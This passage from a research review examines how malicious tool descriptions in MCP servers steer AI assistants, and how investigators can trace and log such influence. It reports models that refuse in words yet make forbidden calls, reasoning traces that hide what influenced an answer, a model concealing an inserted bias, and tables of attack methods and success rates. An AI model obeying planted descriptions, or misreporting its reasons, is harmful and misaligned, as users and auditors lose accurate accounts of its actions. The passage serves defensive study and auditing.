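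OpenAI has since revised the document, publishing a new version on October 29, 2026. The new version organises its guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and includes an updated chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it "philosophically and practically similar" to an earlier version. That judgement is about the document as a whole, so it doesn't establish how the new version ranks tool descriptions.

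Research on training models to rank instructions has a similar gap. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels:

1. the platform's rules
2. the developer's system prompt
3. settings for the individual user
4. the user's message
5. data and tool outputs.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses only two levels, system prompts and user prompts. Neither scheme gives tool descriptions their own level. A model trained this way might treat a description like the system prompt that contains it, or like the output of the tool it describes.

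*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a more flexible method that allows any stretch of text to have its own privilege level, even within a single message. A host could then rank a third-party tool description below the user's request without moving the description to another part of the prompt. Someone would still have to assign the right level to each tool, and the model would have to follow that ranking.

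These gaps could plausibly make models easier to manipulate, but no published experiment appears to have tested this. To test it directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with examples that rank tool descriptions and one without, and then attack both. Developers may also train their models on malicious descriptions without mentioning it in public documents.

### Does training for tool use make models more trusting?

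Syed and Yasaei suggest that training teaches models which sources to trust. Their main evidence is the difference between agent-native and general models. In the tool-poisoning cases, moving the malicious text from the user's message to a tool description lowered the attack's success rate by 7.1 points for agent-native models and 44.0 points for general ones. The gap was smaller across all 98 cases, but differences in model size did not account for it in a statistical analysis.

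Malicious tool descriptions had fairly similar success rates on agent-native and general models, at 53.3% and 46.0%. Agent-native models differed mainly in being more resistant to malicious text from the user. When the same texts appeared in the user's message, they worked about 60% of the time on agent-native models and 90% of the time on general ones.

Two of the agent-native models, GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen3 Next 80B, also responded much like several general models. The text was over 30 points less effective on them in a tool description than in the user's message. The researchers sorted the models by what developers advertise, and models from different companies differ in many other ways. The results are therefore good evidence that models weigh sources differently, but they don't show that training for tool use is the cause.

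### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Wang and colleagues proposed in MCPTox that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. This is somewhat plausible, since to carry out an attack, a model has to understand the malicious instruction, remember it while working on something else, and apply it to the right tool. Their Qwen3 results supported the idea for reasoning, but much less clearly for model size.

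Syed and Yasaei also found that model size had little effect. In the tool-poisoning cases, attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on GPT-OSS 20B and 64.0% on GPT-OSS 120B, which has almost six times as many parameters. DeepSeek V3, the largest model they tested, came fifth. But size is only a rough guide to capability, and the WebMCP study compares older and newer models.

Lee and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table covers the attacks that relied on a tool's name or description. All the percentages refer to calls to the malicious tool itself.

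| Attack | GPT-4o → GPT-5.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average, older → newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description presents the tool as a required step | 72% → 78% | 75% → 38% | 62% | 74% → 59% |
| The same method combined with other manipulation of the tool list | 72% → 78% | 75% → 35% | 70% | 74% → 61% |
| Instruction inside a description of about 1,200 words | 72% → 35% | 0% → 0% | 72% | 36% → 36% |
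| Plausible business name | 75% → 55% | 30% → 50% | 12% | 52% → 39% |
| Description falsely cites a policy | 45% → 18% | 25% → 0% | 32% | 35% → 17% |

On average, four of the five attacks were less effective on the newer models. But the newer group includes Gemini, which has no older counterpart, and this distorts some of the averages. When only the GPT and Claude models are compared, the business name was exactly as effective on the newer models as on the older ones, and the long description, which looks unchanged in the averages, fell from a 36% success rate to about 18%.

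When the description presented the tool as a required step, the attack became half as effective on Claude but slightly more effective on GPT. The increase for GPT, from 72% to 78%, may be noise. Lee and colleagues mention 40 runs for one model in one attack, and if the other figures also rest on 40 runs, the increase is only two or three runs.

Attacks that replaced a legitimate tool with a malicious one of the same name still succeeded at least 82% of the time on every newer model. A better model has little chance of resisting this kind of attack, because the host no longer offers it the real tool.

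These results are evidence against a general rule that newer, more capable models are easier to manipulate. They are weak evidence about uncalled tools, though, because a model could become more reluctant to call a suspicious tool and still change an email address because of that tool's description. The July 2026 tests described earlier bear somewhat more directly on that question, and in those tests too, some recent models resisted almost every attack while others failed more than 40% of the time.

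The findings may differ because the ability to follow instructions helps a model both carry out a malicious instruction and apply its developer's rules about untrusted text. Whether a model acts on the description or resists it would then depend on what its developer taught it. This remains a conjecture, because no published study appears to have varied a model's capability while keeping its safety training the same.

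### Different ways to resist

An attack can fail because the model recognises it, because the model treats the text as irrelevant, or because something else in the context has more influence. In Syed and Yasaei's main trials, models explicitly refused 18.6% of the time and ignored the malicious instruction another 30.1% of the time. These figures combine attacks in user messages, descriptions and outputs, so they don't show how often models recognised a malicious description.

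A model that seems to resist a tool description may just be following a competing instruction from the user, without having noticed anything suspicious. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's molecule test, Qwen2.5 72B called a tool in at least 61% of trials under four of the five prompt wordings. The fifth asked for only the letter of the answer, and the model called a tool in at most 3% of trials. When the researchers removed the request for a particular answer format, it called a tool every time.

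Details that help an attack on one model can make it fail on another. The long description in the WebMCP study surrounded its malicious instruction with text about compliance standards. Claude Opus 4.6 completed its task in all 40 runs without calling the malicious tool, while Gemini called it in 72% of runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the added text may have made Claude less likely to call the tool, although they didn't test this.

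The researchers also tested parts of a tool's definition separately. When they put malicious text only in the parameter notes, Gemini called the tool every time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude never did. All three models had the same tool definition, so placement can't explain why they reacted differently. Training is a likely reason, but the study didn't examine how the companies trained their models.

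Syed and Yasaei looked for an explanation inside two models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained simple classifiers to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones of similar length, using the model's internal values. In Llama, the classifiers were right 87% to 99% of the time when trained and tested on text in the same position. A classifier trained on user messages was right only 50% to 59% of the time on tool descriptions, which is little better than guessing. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern.

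Models may therefore represent a malicious request differently depending on where it appears. If so, a model that has learned to refuse such requests from users might not refuse them in tool descriptions. The researchers did not test whether this difference affects refusals.

They did test whether the internal values affect the output, by copying values from a malicious prompt into a harmless one. In Llama's later layers, this shifted the model's next-word predictions towards those it made after the malicious prompt. But in 44 of the 50 cases, the model's most likely first word was the same for both prompts, so only the other six could show a change in what it would write. In five of those six, copying the values changed the first word to the one that followed the malicious prompt.

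## How can one show that an uncalled description caused an action?

An uncalled tool leaves no entry in a log of tool calls. If an assistant emails an invoice to a stranger, the log shows a call to the trusted email tool with the wrong address. The log would look the same whether a malicious description elsewhere in the context caused this or the model copied the address from an old message.

An investigator can rerun the model without the suspect description, measure which parts of the context the model drew on when it wrote the call, or read the model's own account of its reasons. Only rerunning the model tests cause and effect directly. Measuring what the model drew on is faster and can identify a likely cause, but it requires access to the model's internals. The model's own account is the easiest to get and the least reliable.

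### Removing the description

A removal test compares how often the model behaves in a certain way with the description and without it:

*effect = P(behaviour with the description) − P(behaviour without the description)*

P stands for probability. The runs without the description are matched controls, so they have to use the same model version, settings, user request, other tools and tool results. Because outputs vary, the investigator has to estimate each probability from many runs.

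*CausalArmor* (2026), a defence against injected instructions, uses the same idea. It removes a stretch of text to measure how much that text changes the model's output, and intervenes when untrusted text has more influence than the user's request.

Removing a tool deletes its description, but it also leaves the model with one tool fewer, shortens the context, and moves the later tools up the list. Position alone can have a large effect. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in 30 of 30 responses when that show came first, but in only 4 of 30 when it came last.

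A second control deals with this problem. The investigator replaces the suspect description with a neutral one of the same length and format, in the same place in the list. The total effect then splits into two parts:

- **The effect of the words** is the rate with the malicious description minus the rate with the neutral one.
- **The effect of having another tool** is the rate with the neutral description minus the rate with no tool.

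Few of the experiments described so far included both controls. Paturi and colleagues used only the control without a tool. Syed and Yasaei's control kept the tools but removed the malicious text, which isolates the effect of the words.

### An example with invented numbers

A coding assistant normally runs a security scan before it publishes code. Someone has added a formatting tool whose description is meant to make the assistant skip the scan. An investigator gives the assistant the same 200 requests under each of three conditions. All counts are invented.

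| Condition | Runs | Scan skipped, formatting tool not called | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious description | 200 | 62 | 31% |
| Neutral description of equal length | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| No formatting tool | 200 | 16 | 8% |

The total effect is 23 percentage points. The words account for 19 of these and the presence of another tool for 4.

Runs in which the assistant calls the formatting tool are not evidence about an uncalled tool. But discarding them could bias the comparison, because the description may affect whether the assistant calls the tool. It is safer to keep them in the total and count them as runs without the behaviour, as the table does.

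Chance could account for part of each difference. The standard error of a difference between two independent rates is the square root of *p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂*, where *p* is a rate and *n* the number of runs. For the 19-point effect of the words, it is 4.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 11 to 27 points, so the words almost certainly made a difference. For the effect of another tool, the interval runs from −2 to 10 points, so that effect may be zero. With 800 runs per condition and the same percentages, this second interval would narrow to between 1 and 7 points. With only 20 runs per condition, even the effect of the words would have a margin of error of about 25 points.

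This formula fails when a behaviour never occurs, because it gives a margin of error of zero. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) use exact intervals instead in *Mind the GAP*, their study of agents that refuse in words but act anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden calls on 648 legitimate requests, and they report an interval of 0% to 1% for that rate.

Repeated runs of the same request also provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each configuration three times and point out that such runs are correlated, which makes ordinary standard errors too small. When they kept only one run per configuration, 13 of the 16 significant differences remained significant.

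A removal test gives a rate across many runs, but an investigator usually wants to explain one incident. In the invented example, the assistant skipped 62 scans with the malicious description and would have skipped about 24 with the neutral one. The malicious description therefore caused at least 38 of the 62 skips, or about 61%. For any particular skipped scan, the investigator could say only that the description was probably the cause.

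The email attack is easier to attribute to the description. The rate of redirected emails without the description is close to zero, so if the rate with it is well above zero, the description caused nearly all of the redirections.

### When two descriptions are each enough

Removing one description at a time can miss the cause, for example when two malicious servers both supply descriptions that redirect emails to the same address.

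| Malicious descriptions in the context | Emails redirected |
|---|---|
| A and B | 60% |
| A only | 59% |
| B only | 58% |
| Neither | 1% |

Removing description A lowers the rate by 2 points and removing description B lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 59. Each description looks harmless when removed alone because the other still causes the action.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide that effect between the two descriptions. It averages what each description adds over every order in which they could enter the context. A adds 58 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 30. B adds 57 or 1, an average of 29. The two shares add up to the total effect of 59 points.

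*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies Shapley values to the steps of an agent's run. In a test on an artificial process with known causes, two steps had a combined effect of 0.91. The method credited them with 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step with almost nothing.

The number of combinations of descriptions doubles with each additional description, so an assistant with 30 tools has more than a billion. Shah's method limits the work by sampling combinations within a fixed budget. An investigator could also start by removing all the descriptions that came from untrusted servers at once, and look for individual causes only if the behaviour stops.

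### Scoring a recorded call

A cheaper form of removal uses the call the model has already written. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) compares how probable that output is with a piece of the context and without it:

*score = average log-probability per token with the piece − average log-probability per token without it*

A score of 0.7 means that each token of the call was, on average, about twice as likely with the description present. The method requires the model's token probabilities but not hundreds of fresh runs.

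This method has two weaknesses when the suspected cause is an uncalled tool's description. First, if an attacker redirects an email, only the address may change, and averaging over the whole call would dilute the effect. Scoring the address alone would avoid this. Second, the method leaves the model's earlier text in place. If the reasoning trace already contains the attacker's address, the model can copy it from there, so removing the description may barely change the score.

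To avoid the second problem, the investigator has to rerun everything after the description entered the context. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies a similar method to individual steps. It replaces one step of a failed run, keeps the earlier steps and reruns the later ones. It counts a step as responsible if at least one replacement turns the failure into a success. This rule is inspired by Halpern and Pearl's philosophical work on what it means for one event to cause another.

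That rule is risky for behaviour that occurs only some of the time. In the invented scan example, the assistant ran the scan in 69% of runs even with the malicious description present. If it also ran the scan in a single rerun without the description, that would be only weak evidence that the description had caused it to skip the scan.

### Tracing the decision inside the model

Wang and colleagues built MindGuard to detect tool poisoning from evidence inside the model as it writes a call. They distinguish two ways of monitoring an agent. *Behaviour-level* monitoring follows the chain of calls, so it shows a user's request followed by a call to the email tool. *Decision-level* monitoring traces which parts of the context shaped that call, and could reveal that the email's recipient came from the description of an unrelated tool.

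MindGuard defines a call as secure at the decision level if no malicious tool's influence on it exceeds a set threshold. Since nobody knows in advance which tools are malicious, a practical version applies the limit to any source that a policy forbids. The default policy forbids influence from every tool except the one the model called.

MindGuard measures influence by the attention the model pays to each source as it writes the call. It works in four steps:

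1. **Find the tokens.** MindGuard locates the tokens of the user's request, each tool's description and any earlier tool results. It also splits the new call into the tool's name and its arguments.
2. **Clean up the attention values.** It combines the values from all the model's layers, giving the middle layers the most weight. It then removes "attention sinks", which are tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they mean.
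3. **Build a graph.** For each source and each part of the call, it squares the attention values and adds them up. Squaring stops thousands of tiny values from adding up to a large one. The totals become the weights of the links in a graph.
4. **Look for an anomaly.** For each uncalled tool, it divides the weight of that tool's link by the combined weight of the links from the user's request and the called tool's description. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, MindGuard flags the call and names the uncalled tool as the source.

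Splitting the call in step 1 lets MindGuard catch both kinds of attack. A strong link from an uncalled tool to the called tool's name suggests that the uncalled tool's description made the model choose a different tool, while a strong link to the arguments suggests that the description changed a detail such as the recipient.

Without the cleaning step, average precision on one Qwen3 model fell by 36%, so raw attention values would be poor evidence.

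### How well MindGuard works

Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on seven model configurations, using attacks from MCPTox. They measured average precision, which summarises what share of flagged calls are real attacks across all possible thresholds. It was 94% to 99% when the harmless calls came from conversations with no poisoned descriptions, and 82% to 98% when they came from conversations containing a poisoned description that had no effect.

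The lower range is more relevant after an incident, when the investigator may already have found a malicious description and needs to know whether it influenced this call.

MindGuard also named the correct tool in 95% to 100% of cases, but this figure covers only the attacks it had already detected.

The choice of threshold involves a trade-off, shown here for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning.

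| Threshold | Attacks flagged | False alarms, ineffective poisoned description present | False alarms, no poisoned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.6% | 30.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 95.1% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.7 | 91.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 87.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Wang and colleagues give two examples of subtler attacks on this model. In one, a description led the model to delete an email that the user only wanted to mark as read (ratio 0.51). In the other, a description shifted the longitude of a driving destination (ratio 0.38). The researchers say MindGuard can still identify both, but of the four thresholds in the table, only 0.3 would catch the changed destination, and that setting also flags about one in twelve calls in clean conversations.

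False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday monitoring, where attacks are presumably rare. If one call in 1,000 were poisoned, MindGuard at a threshold of 0.5 would flag about 10 real attacks and about 190 harmless calls in every 10,000 calls.

MindGuard takes less than a second per call and uses no extra tokens, but it needs the model's attention values, which companies with closed models don't normally share. Wang and colleagues therefore intend it mainly for those companies and for organisations that run open models themselves.

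### Is attention evidence of cause?

A model can attend strongly to a piece of text that makes no difference to its output. Wang and colleagues accept that attention is "not strictly causal" and that they can't guarantee perfect detection, but they argue that a practical signal doesn't need a complete causal interpretation. To change a call, a malicious description has to draw the model's decision away from the user's request, and attention is the mechanism that weighs one piece of text against another. They also argue that individual parts of the attention mechanism can be misleading, but that the total across all layers is more stable.

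The test results partly support this reply. The researchers knew which descriptions were poisoned and which attacks had worked, and MindGuard's ratio usually matched this information. This shows that attention tends to accompany influence in attacks like those in MCPTox, but not that the model would have acted differently on a particular call without the description. The researchers also prove that any call that passes MindGuard's check meets their definition of security, but the proof uses attention as its measure of influence, so it can't answer the objection.

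A strong link isn't always a sign of an attack either. Some honest descriptions have to affect how the model uses other tools, such as the description of the payment tool that needs a basket total first. MindGuard's default policy would treat this influence as suspicious.

A stricter internal test is to change the model's internal values and see whether the output changes, as Syed and Yasaei did when they copied values between prompts. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies this test to the steps in a reasoning trace. It copies internal values from a version of the trace with one altered step into the original run, at the tokens where the model stated that step. The step passes only if the answer changes to the one the altered step implies. A change to any other answer doesn't count, because the copying might have disrupted the model.

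Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better explanation. *Would this change your answer?* checked explanations of models' behaviour against counterfactual experiments, and interpretability tools did not improve the explanations.

### When a model refuses in words and acts anyway

The model's own text is the easiest evidence to obtain. But a model can refuse in writing and still make the harmful call, so a written refusal does not show that a malicious description failed.

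Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated jobs in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Users asked for sensitive data, sometimes using known jailbreak techniques, and the tools would return it to any caller. The researchers checked separately whether the model refused in its final reply and whether it had made a forbidden call.

They also varied the system prompt. Under a prompt that urged caution, all six models still sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in words, for a total of 219 cases. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call in 7.2% of the runs it refused.

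Some of these refusals may not be contradictions. The final reply comes after the tool calls, so a model could fetch the data, then identify it as sensitive and refuse to pass it on.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) avoid most of this problem in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven small open models a tool for fetching a web page, along with harmful requests that included a page's address. They then looked for refusals in the same turn as the call, before the model had received the page. Of the harmful calls the models chose to make, 33.6% came with a written refusal (95% confidence interval 31.1% to 36.2%). The share was 46.6% for Mistral Nemo and zero for Mistral 7B, which seldom called the tool for harmful requests.

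But refusing in words and declining to call a tool are partly linked. Nawal and colleagues trained the models on plain-text refusals that involved no tools. In the three models that still used the tool normally for harmless requests, harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 percentage points.

Both studies show that a written refusal doesn't prove that the model withheld the call. But the harmful requests came from users, not tool descriptions, so the results don't measure how often a model would refuse a malicious description in words and follow it anyway.

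A reasoning trace can be just as misleading if an investigator reads only part of it. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it and wrote that it should follow proper security practices. It then tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the tools' access controls would decide whether the user had permission.

### Do reasoning traces disclose what influenced an answer?

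Researchers call a reasoning trace *faithful* if it reflects what influenced the model. To test faithfulness, they need to know in advance what the influence was, and they usually find it with a removal test.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 cases, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint.

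One language model classified 69.7% of the traces as acknowledging the hint. A combination of keyword rules and three other models classified 82.6% that way. By the first method, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models tested, and it also varied widely by type of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
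| An expert believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gave this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The metadata hint is probably the closest to a tool description, because it appeared as structured text about the question. By both methods, 30% to 40% of traces left this hint out. For the expert's opinion, their results differ so much that it is hard to say how often the traces were faithful.

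Young also cites earlier work that found lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, perhaps because the hints were more explicit. Some traces that didn't mention the hint may also have left nothing out, because Young ran each question once with each hint, and a model might have switched to the hinted answer for another reason.

The answer that users see reveals much less than the trace. In 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the answer and the trace for words related to the hint.

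| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

With GPT-OSS 120B, 93.0% of the traces contained such words, but none of the 819 answers did. These figures measure disclosure only loosely, because a keyword search can't distinguish a model that relied on the hint from one that only mentioned it. They still suggest that an investigator who has only the final answer will often find no mention of what influenced it.

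Asking the model afterwards why it acted may not reveal the cause. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a reason for leaving out Einstein into DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before it wrote a list. The model left him out, but when they asked why, it gave respectable academic reasons instead of the inserted one. In one example, it wrote in its reasoning about the follow-up question that it could not reveal the bias.

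Newer models also leave influences on their decisions out of their explanations. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 with altered versions of the same scenarios. Some alterations substantially changed the models' decisions but did not appear in their explanations. The comparison is imperfect because a changed number is easier to name than a change in how a passage is written. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, the more capable of two models had the more faithful reasoning. As tasks got harder, the weaker model's stated reasoning had less to do with its answer.

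A model sometimes follows an injected instruction without writing any reasoning for an investigator to read. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes GPT-5 doing this on a web page, perhaps because the injected text also included an instruction to be brief. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, wrote a justification for clicking the injected button. That trace would help an investigator because it shows that the model had read the malicious text and how it interpreted it.

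Traces may become less useful as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

### After an incident

Each kind of evidence answers a somewhat different question, and the costs are very different.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it requires | Main cost |
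|---|---|---|---|
| Removal with a neutral control | Whether the description makes the behaviour more likely, and by how much | The full context and the same model version | Often hundreds of runs per condition |
| MindGuard | Which uncalled tool has an unusually strong link to the call | Attention values from the model | Under a second per call, plus access to the model's internals |
| The model's own account | What the model wrote about the description, if anything | A saved trace or reply | Time to read it, and a high risk of omissions |

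It makes sense to start with the evidence that is easier to collect. If a trace mentions a description, or MindGuard links one to the call, the investigator can remove that description and check whether the action still occurs. A description may have caused the action even if the trace doesn't mention it.

According to Shah, the best systems that use another language model to read the log and name the cause identify the right step only about 14% of the time on a standard test. This is partly because a harmful action is usually chosen at one step and carried out at another.

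*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) explains why even a complete text record may not be enough to reproduce a run. The run may have depended on hidden state, made irreversible changes, or used outside services that have since changed. Reproducing it exactly can require a snapshot of the whole environment and the random seeds.

For many attacks through uncalled tools, the investigator can avoid most of this by stopping each rerun as soon as the model writes the call in question. An email addressed to the wrong recipient is already evidence of steering, so the investigator doesn't need to send it. Recorded tool results can stand in for the earlier steps, as long as the model makes the same earlier calls. If it makes different calls without the description, the record won't contain their results, and the investigator will need a working copy of the tools.

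*AgentTracer* (2026) reconstructs attacks after the fact by taking the links between decisions from the model's reasoning. Because that reasoning may be unfaithful, it checks the links against the calls that actually ran. This check is sensible, but it is limited when the malicious tool was never called. The log can confirm that the email went to the wrong address, but it contains no call to the malicious tool that could confirm where the address came from.

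A removal test that finds no difference can also mislead. The investigator may have run too few trials, or a second description may have had the same effect. The description may also act only under a condition that the reruns didn't reproduce, such as the phrase "thank you" in Trail of Bits' example. The investigator should therefore first rerun the user's exact words with the conversation that led up to the incident, then try other requests.

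## What must an audit cover besides tool calls?

An audit has to cover everything the model read, including the descriptions of tools it never called. To rerun a model without a suspect description, investigators need a record of that description and the rest of the context, but the most widely shared logging conventions leave out tool descriptions by default. Researchers have also tried to stop malicious descriptions before they do harm, using methods such as signing descriptions, rewriting them from a tool's code, comparing them with that code, and hiding tools from one another.

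### One email, two records

Suppose a small firm connects its assistant to two MCP servers, one for email and one for converting currencies. An employee asks the assistant to email an invoice to a client, Priya, but the invoice goes to a stranger. The details are invented, but Li and Gao reproduced this attack in several real applications.

A log of tool calls contains three entries:

| Time | Log of calls |
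|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | User: "Email the March invoice to priya@client.example." |
| 09:14:05 | Model calls `send_email` with the recipient `accounts@other.example` |
| 09:14:06 | Email server reports that it sent the message |

This log doesn't show where the wrong address came from. An investigator could easily blame the email server, because no other server appears in the log.

A record of the full context has more entries:

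| Time | Record of the full context |
|---|---|
| 09:00:10 | Host loads `send_email` from the email server, with the same description as last month |
| 09:00:11 | Host loads `convert_currency` from the currency server, with a new description that contains a false rule about email recipients and the address `accounts@other.example` |
| 09:14:02 | Host sends the system message, both descriptions and the user's request to a named version of the model |
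| 09:14:05 | Model calls `send_email` with the recipient `accounts@other.example` |
| 09:14:06 | Email server reports that it sent the message |

Before the call, the stranger's address appears only in the description of a tool that the model never called. This is strong evidence that the description was the cause, and the record contains what an investigator needs to confirm it with a removal test.

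The full record would also change how the firm responds. With only the log of calls, the firm might disconnect the email server and leave the malicious currency server in place. If it also knows what the model read, it can remove the currency server and search for every other conversation in which the model read the same description.

### What the record needs to contain

| Item | Why an investigator needs it |
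|---|---|
| Exact text of every description in the context, including parameter notes | The cause may be a tool that the model never called |
| Order of the descriptions | Order can affect which tool the model chooses and which one the host runs |
| Server that supplied each description, with its address | Different servers can use the same name |
| Version or fingerprint of each description | The owner may have changed the text after the user approved it |
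| Times when each description entered and left the context | Hosts can load descriptions late or reuse saved ones |
| Exact model version and settings | A different version may behave differently in a rerun |
| System message, conversation and tool results | These may contain another cause, and a rerun needs them |
| Calls as the model wrote them, calls as the host ran them, and the final answer | The host may change or refuse a call, and some attacks change only the answer |

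Li and Gao found a case where both the order and the source of tools mattered. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always ran the one listed first, even if the model had chosen the other. They found this by comparing OpenAI's logs of the model's requests and responses with what Cursor ran. A log containing only the tool's short name would not have shown the mistake.

The server's name isn't enough to identify the source. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specification warns that server names may not be unique. Control of a server can also change hands. In the registries they studied, Li and Gao found 212 servers whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts. Anyone could register those account names and publish new servers under them. An attacker could have hijacked another 304 servers because their owners had renamed their accounts.

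The times matter because a host's current list of tools may not match what the model read. The July 2026 specification lets a server state how long a client may reuse a saved tool list. Old conversations can also mention tools that the user has since removed. None of the four applications in Li and Gao's study checked whether a tool the model requested still existed.

Saving a server's tool descriptions is much more reliable than asking the server for them after an incident. A malicious owner can restore the harmless text. The specification also allows the list of tools to depend on the credentials in the request, so an investigator who connects with a different account may get a different list.

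The best copy to audit is the text the host sent to the model, since some hosts edit tool descriptions before sending them. Even that copy may be incomplete because the model's provider can add text that isn't visible to the host.

### What standard logs record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies which details a monitoring program should record when an application calls a model.

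| Detail | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|
| Type of operation and model provider | Yes, required |
| Name of the requested model | Yes, if available |
| Name of the model that responded | Recommended |
| Number of tokens in and out | Recommended |
| System instructions | No, a developer has to turn this on |
| Conversation sent to the model | No, a developer has to turn this on |
| Model's output | No, a developer has to turn this on |
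| Tool definitions | No, a developer has to turn this on |

The conventions advise against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. In the invoice example, a default record of the model call would include the model's name and the number of tokens it read. The malicious description would raise the token count slightly, but nobody could recover its text from the record.

Turning on the setting for tool definitions would capture the malicious text, but it might not capture where the text came from. The example in the conventions includes a tool's name, description and parameters but has no field for the server, the version or the time it was loaded, so a developer who wants those details has to add them.

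These rules may change. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, after the version described here, so that it could revise and version them independently. As of August 21, the new repository had no official release and still marked the conventions as in development.

The MCP specification recommends that clients log tool usage for audits, but its chapter on tools doesn't recommend logging the descriptions that the model reads. It also recommends logging a warning when a client rejects a tool because of certain technical errors. A client that follows this advice may therefore have a record of a malformed tool that never reached the model, but no record of a well-formed malicious tool whose description the model read.

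MCP also has no standard field for a tool's version or signature. Servers should notify clients when their list of tools changes, but only subscribed clients receive the notice, and a malicious server can omit it. To detect changes, a host therefore has to compare each new description with a saved copy.

The July 2026 revision makes the host's own records more important. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that organisations now have to inspect every request, and that the revision moves responsibility for security from the protocol to developers and the machines where agents run. Because the revision also dropped sessions, the host needs its own identifier to link the messages of one conversation. OpenTelemetry has a field for this identifier, which programs should fill in when they have one.

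According to Model Context Protocol's announcement, the same revision began to retire MCP's Logging feature, which servers use to send log messages to clients. This makes little difference to auditing uncalled tools because the host assembles the context and can best record it.

### Trust rules and approval screens

MCP requires clients to treat tool annotations, such as labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification's chapter on tools has no equivalent rule for descriptions, even though a description can contain paragraphs of instructions that go straight to the model.

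Model Context Protocol explained in March 2026 that a client should assume a tool without annotations can change things. Following this rule wouldn't have protected the firm, because it matters only when the model calls the tool, and the model never called the currency converter.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, conclude that MCP's vulnerabilities are particularly serious on the client side. That fits this case, because the client's host is the only part of the system that handles both the malicious description and the email call.

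The specification recommends that applications show users which tools the model can use. Li and Gao's 2025 survey of Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline found two ways of displaying servers. A simple display showed the server's name, its connection status and an on-off switch. A complete display also listed each tool's description and parameters. A user with the simple display could not notice a malicious description there.

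All except Cline hid the arguments of individual calls by default, and users could turn on automatic approval, which removed the prompt. These applications may have changed since 2025.

Even a screen with the full arguments wouldn't show where the strange address came from, so an employee who refused the call might try again and get the same result. The screen would be more useful if it showed that the recipient's address doesn't appear in the user's request.

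### Storage, privacy and confidential prompts

Storage is the easiest of these problems to solve. Anthropic estimates that the tools of five typical servers take up 55,000 tokens, or about 220 kilobytes of text at four characters per token. Saving all of it for each of 1,000 daily model calls would take about 220 megabytes a day.

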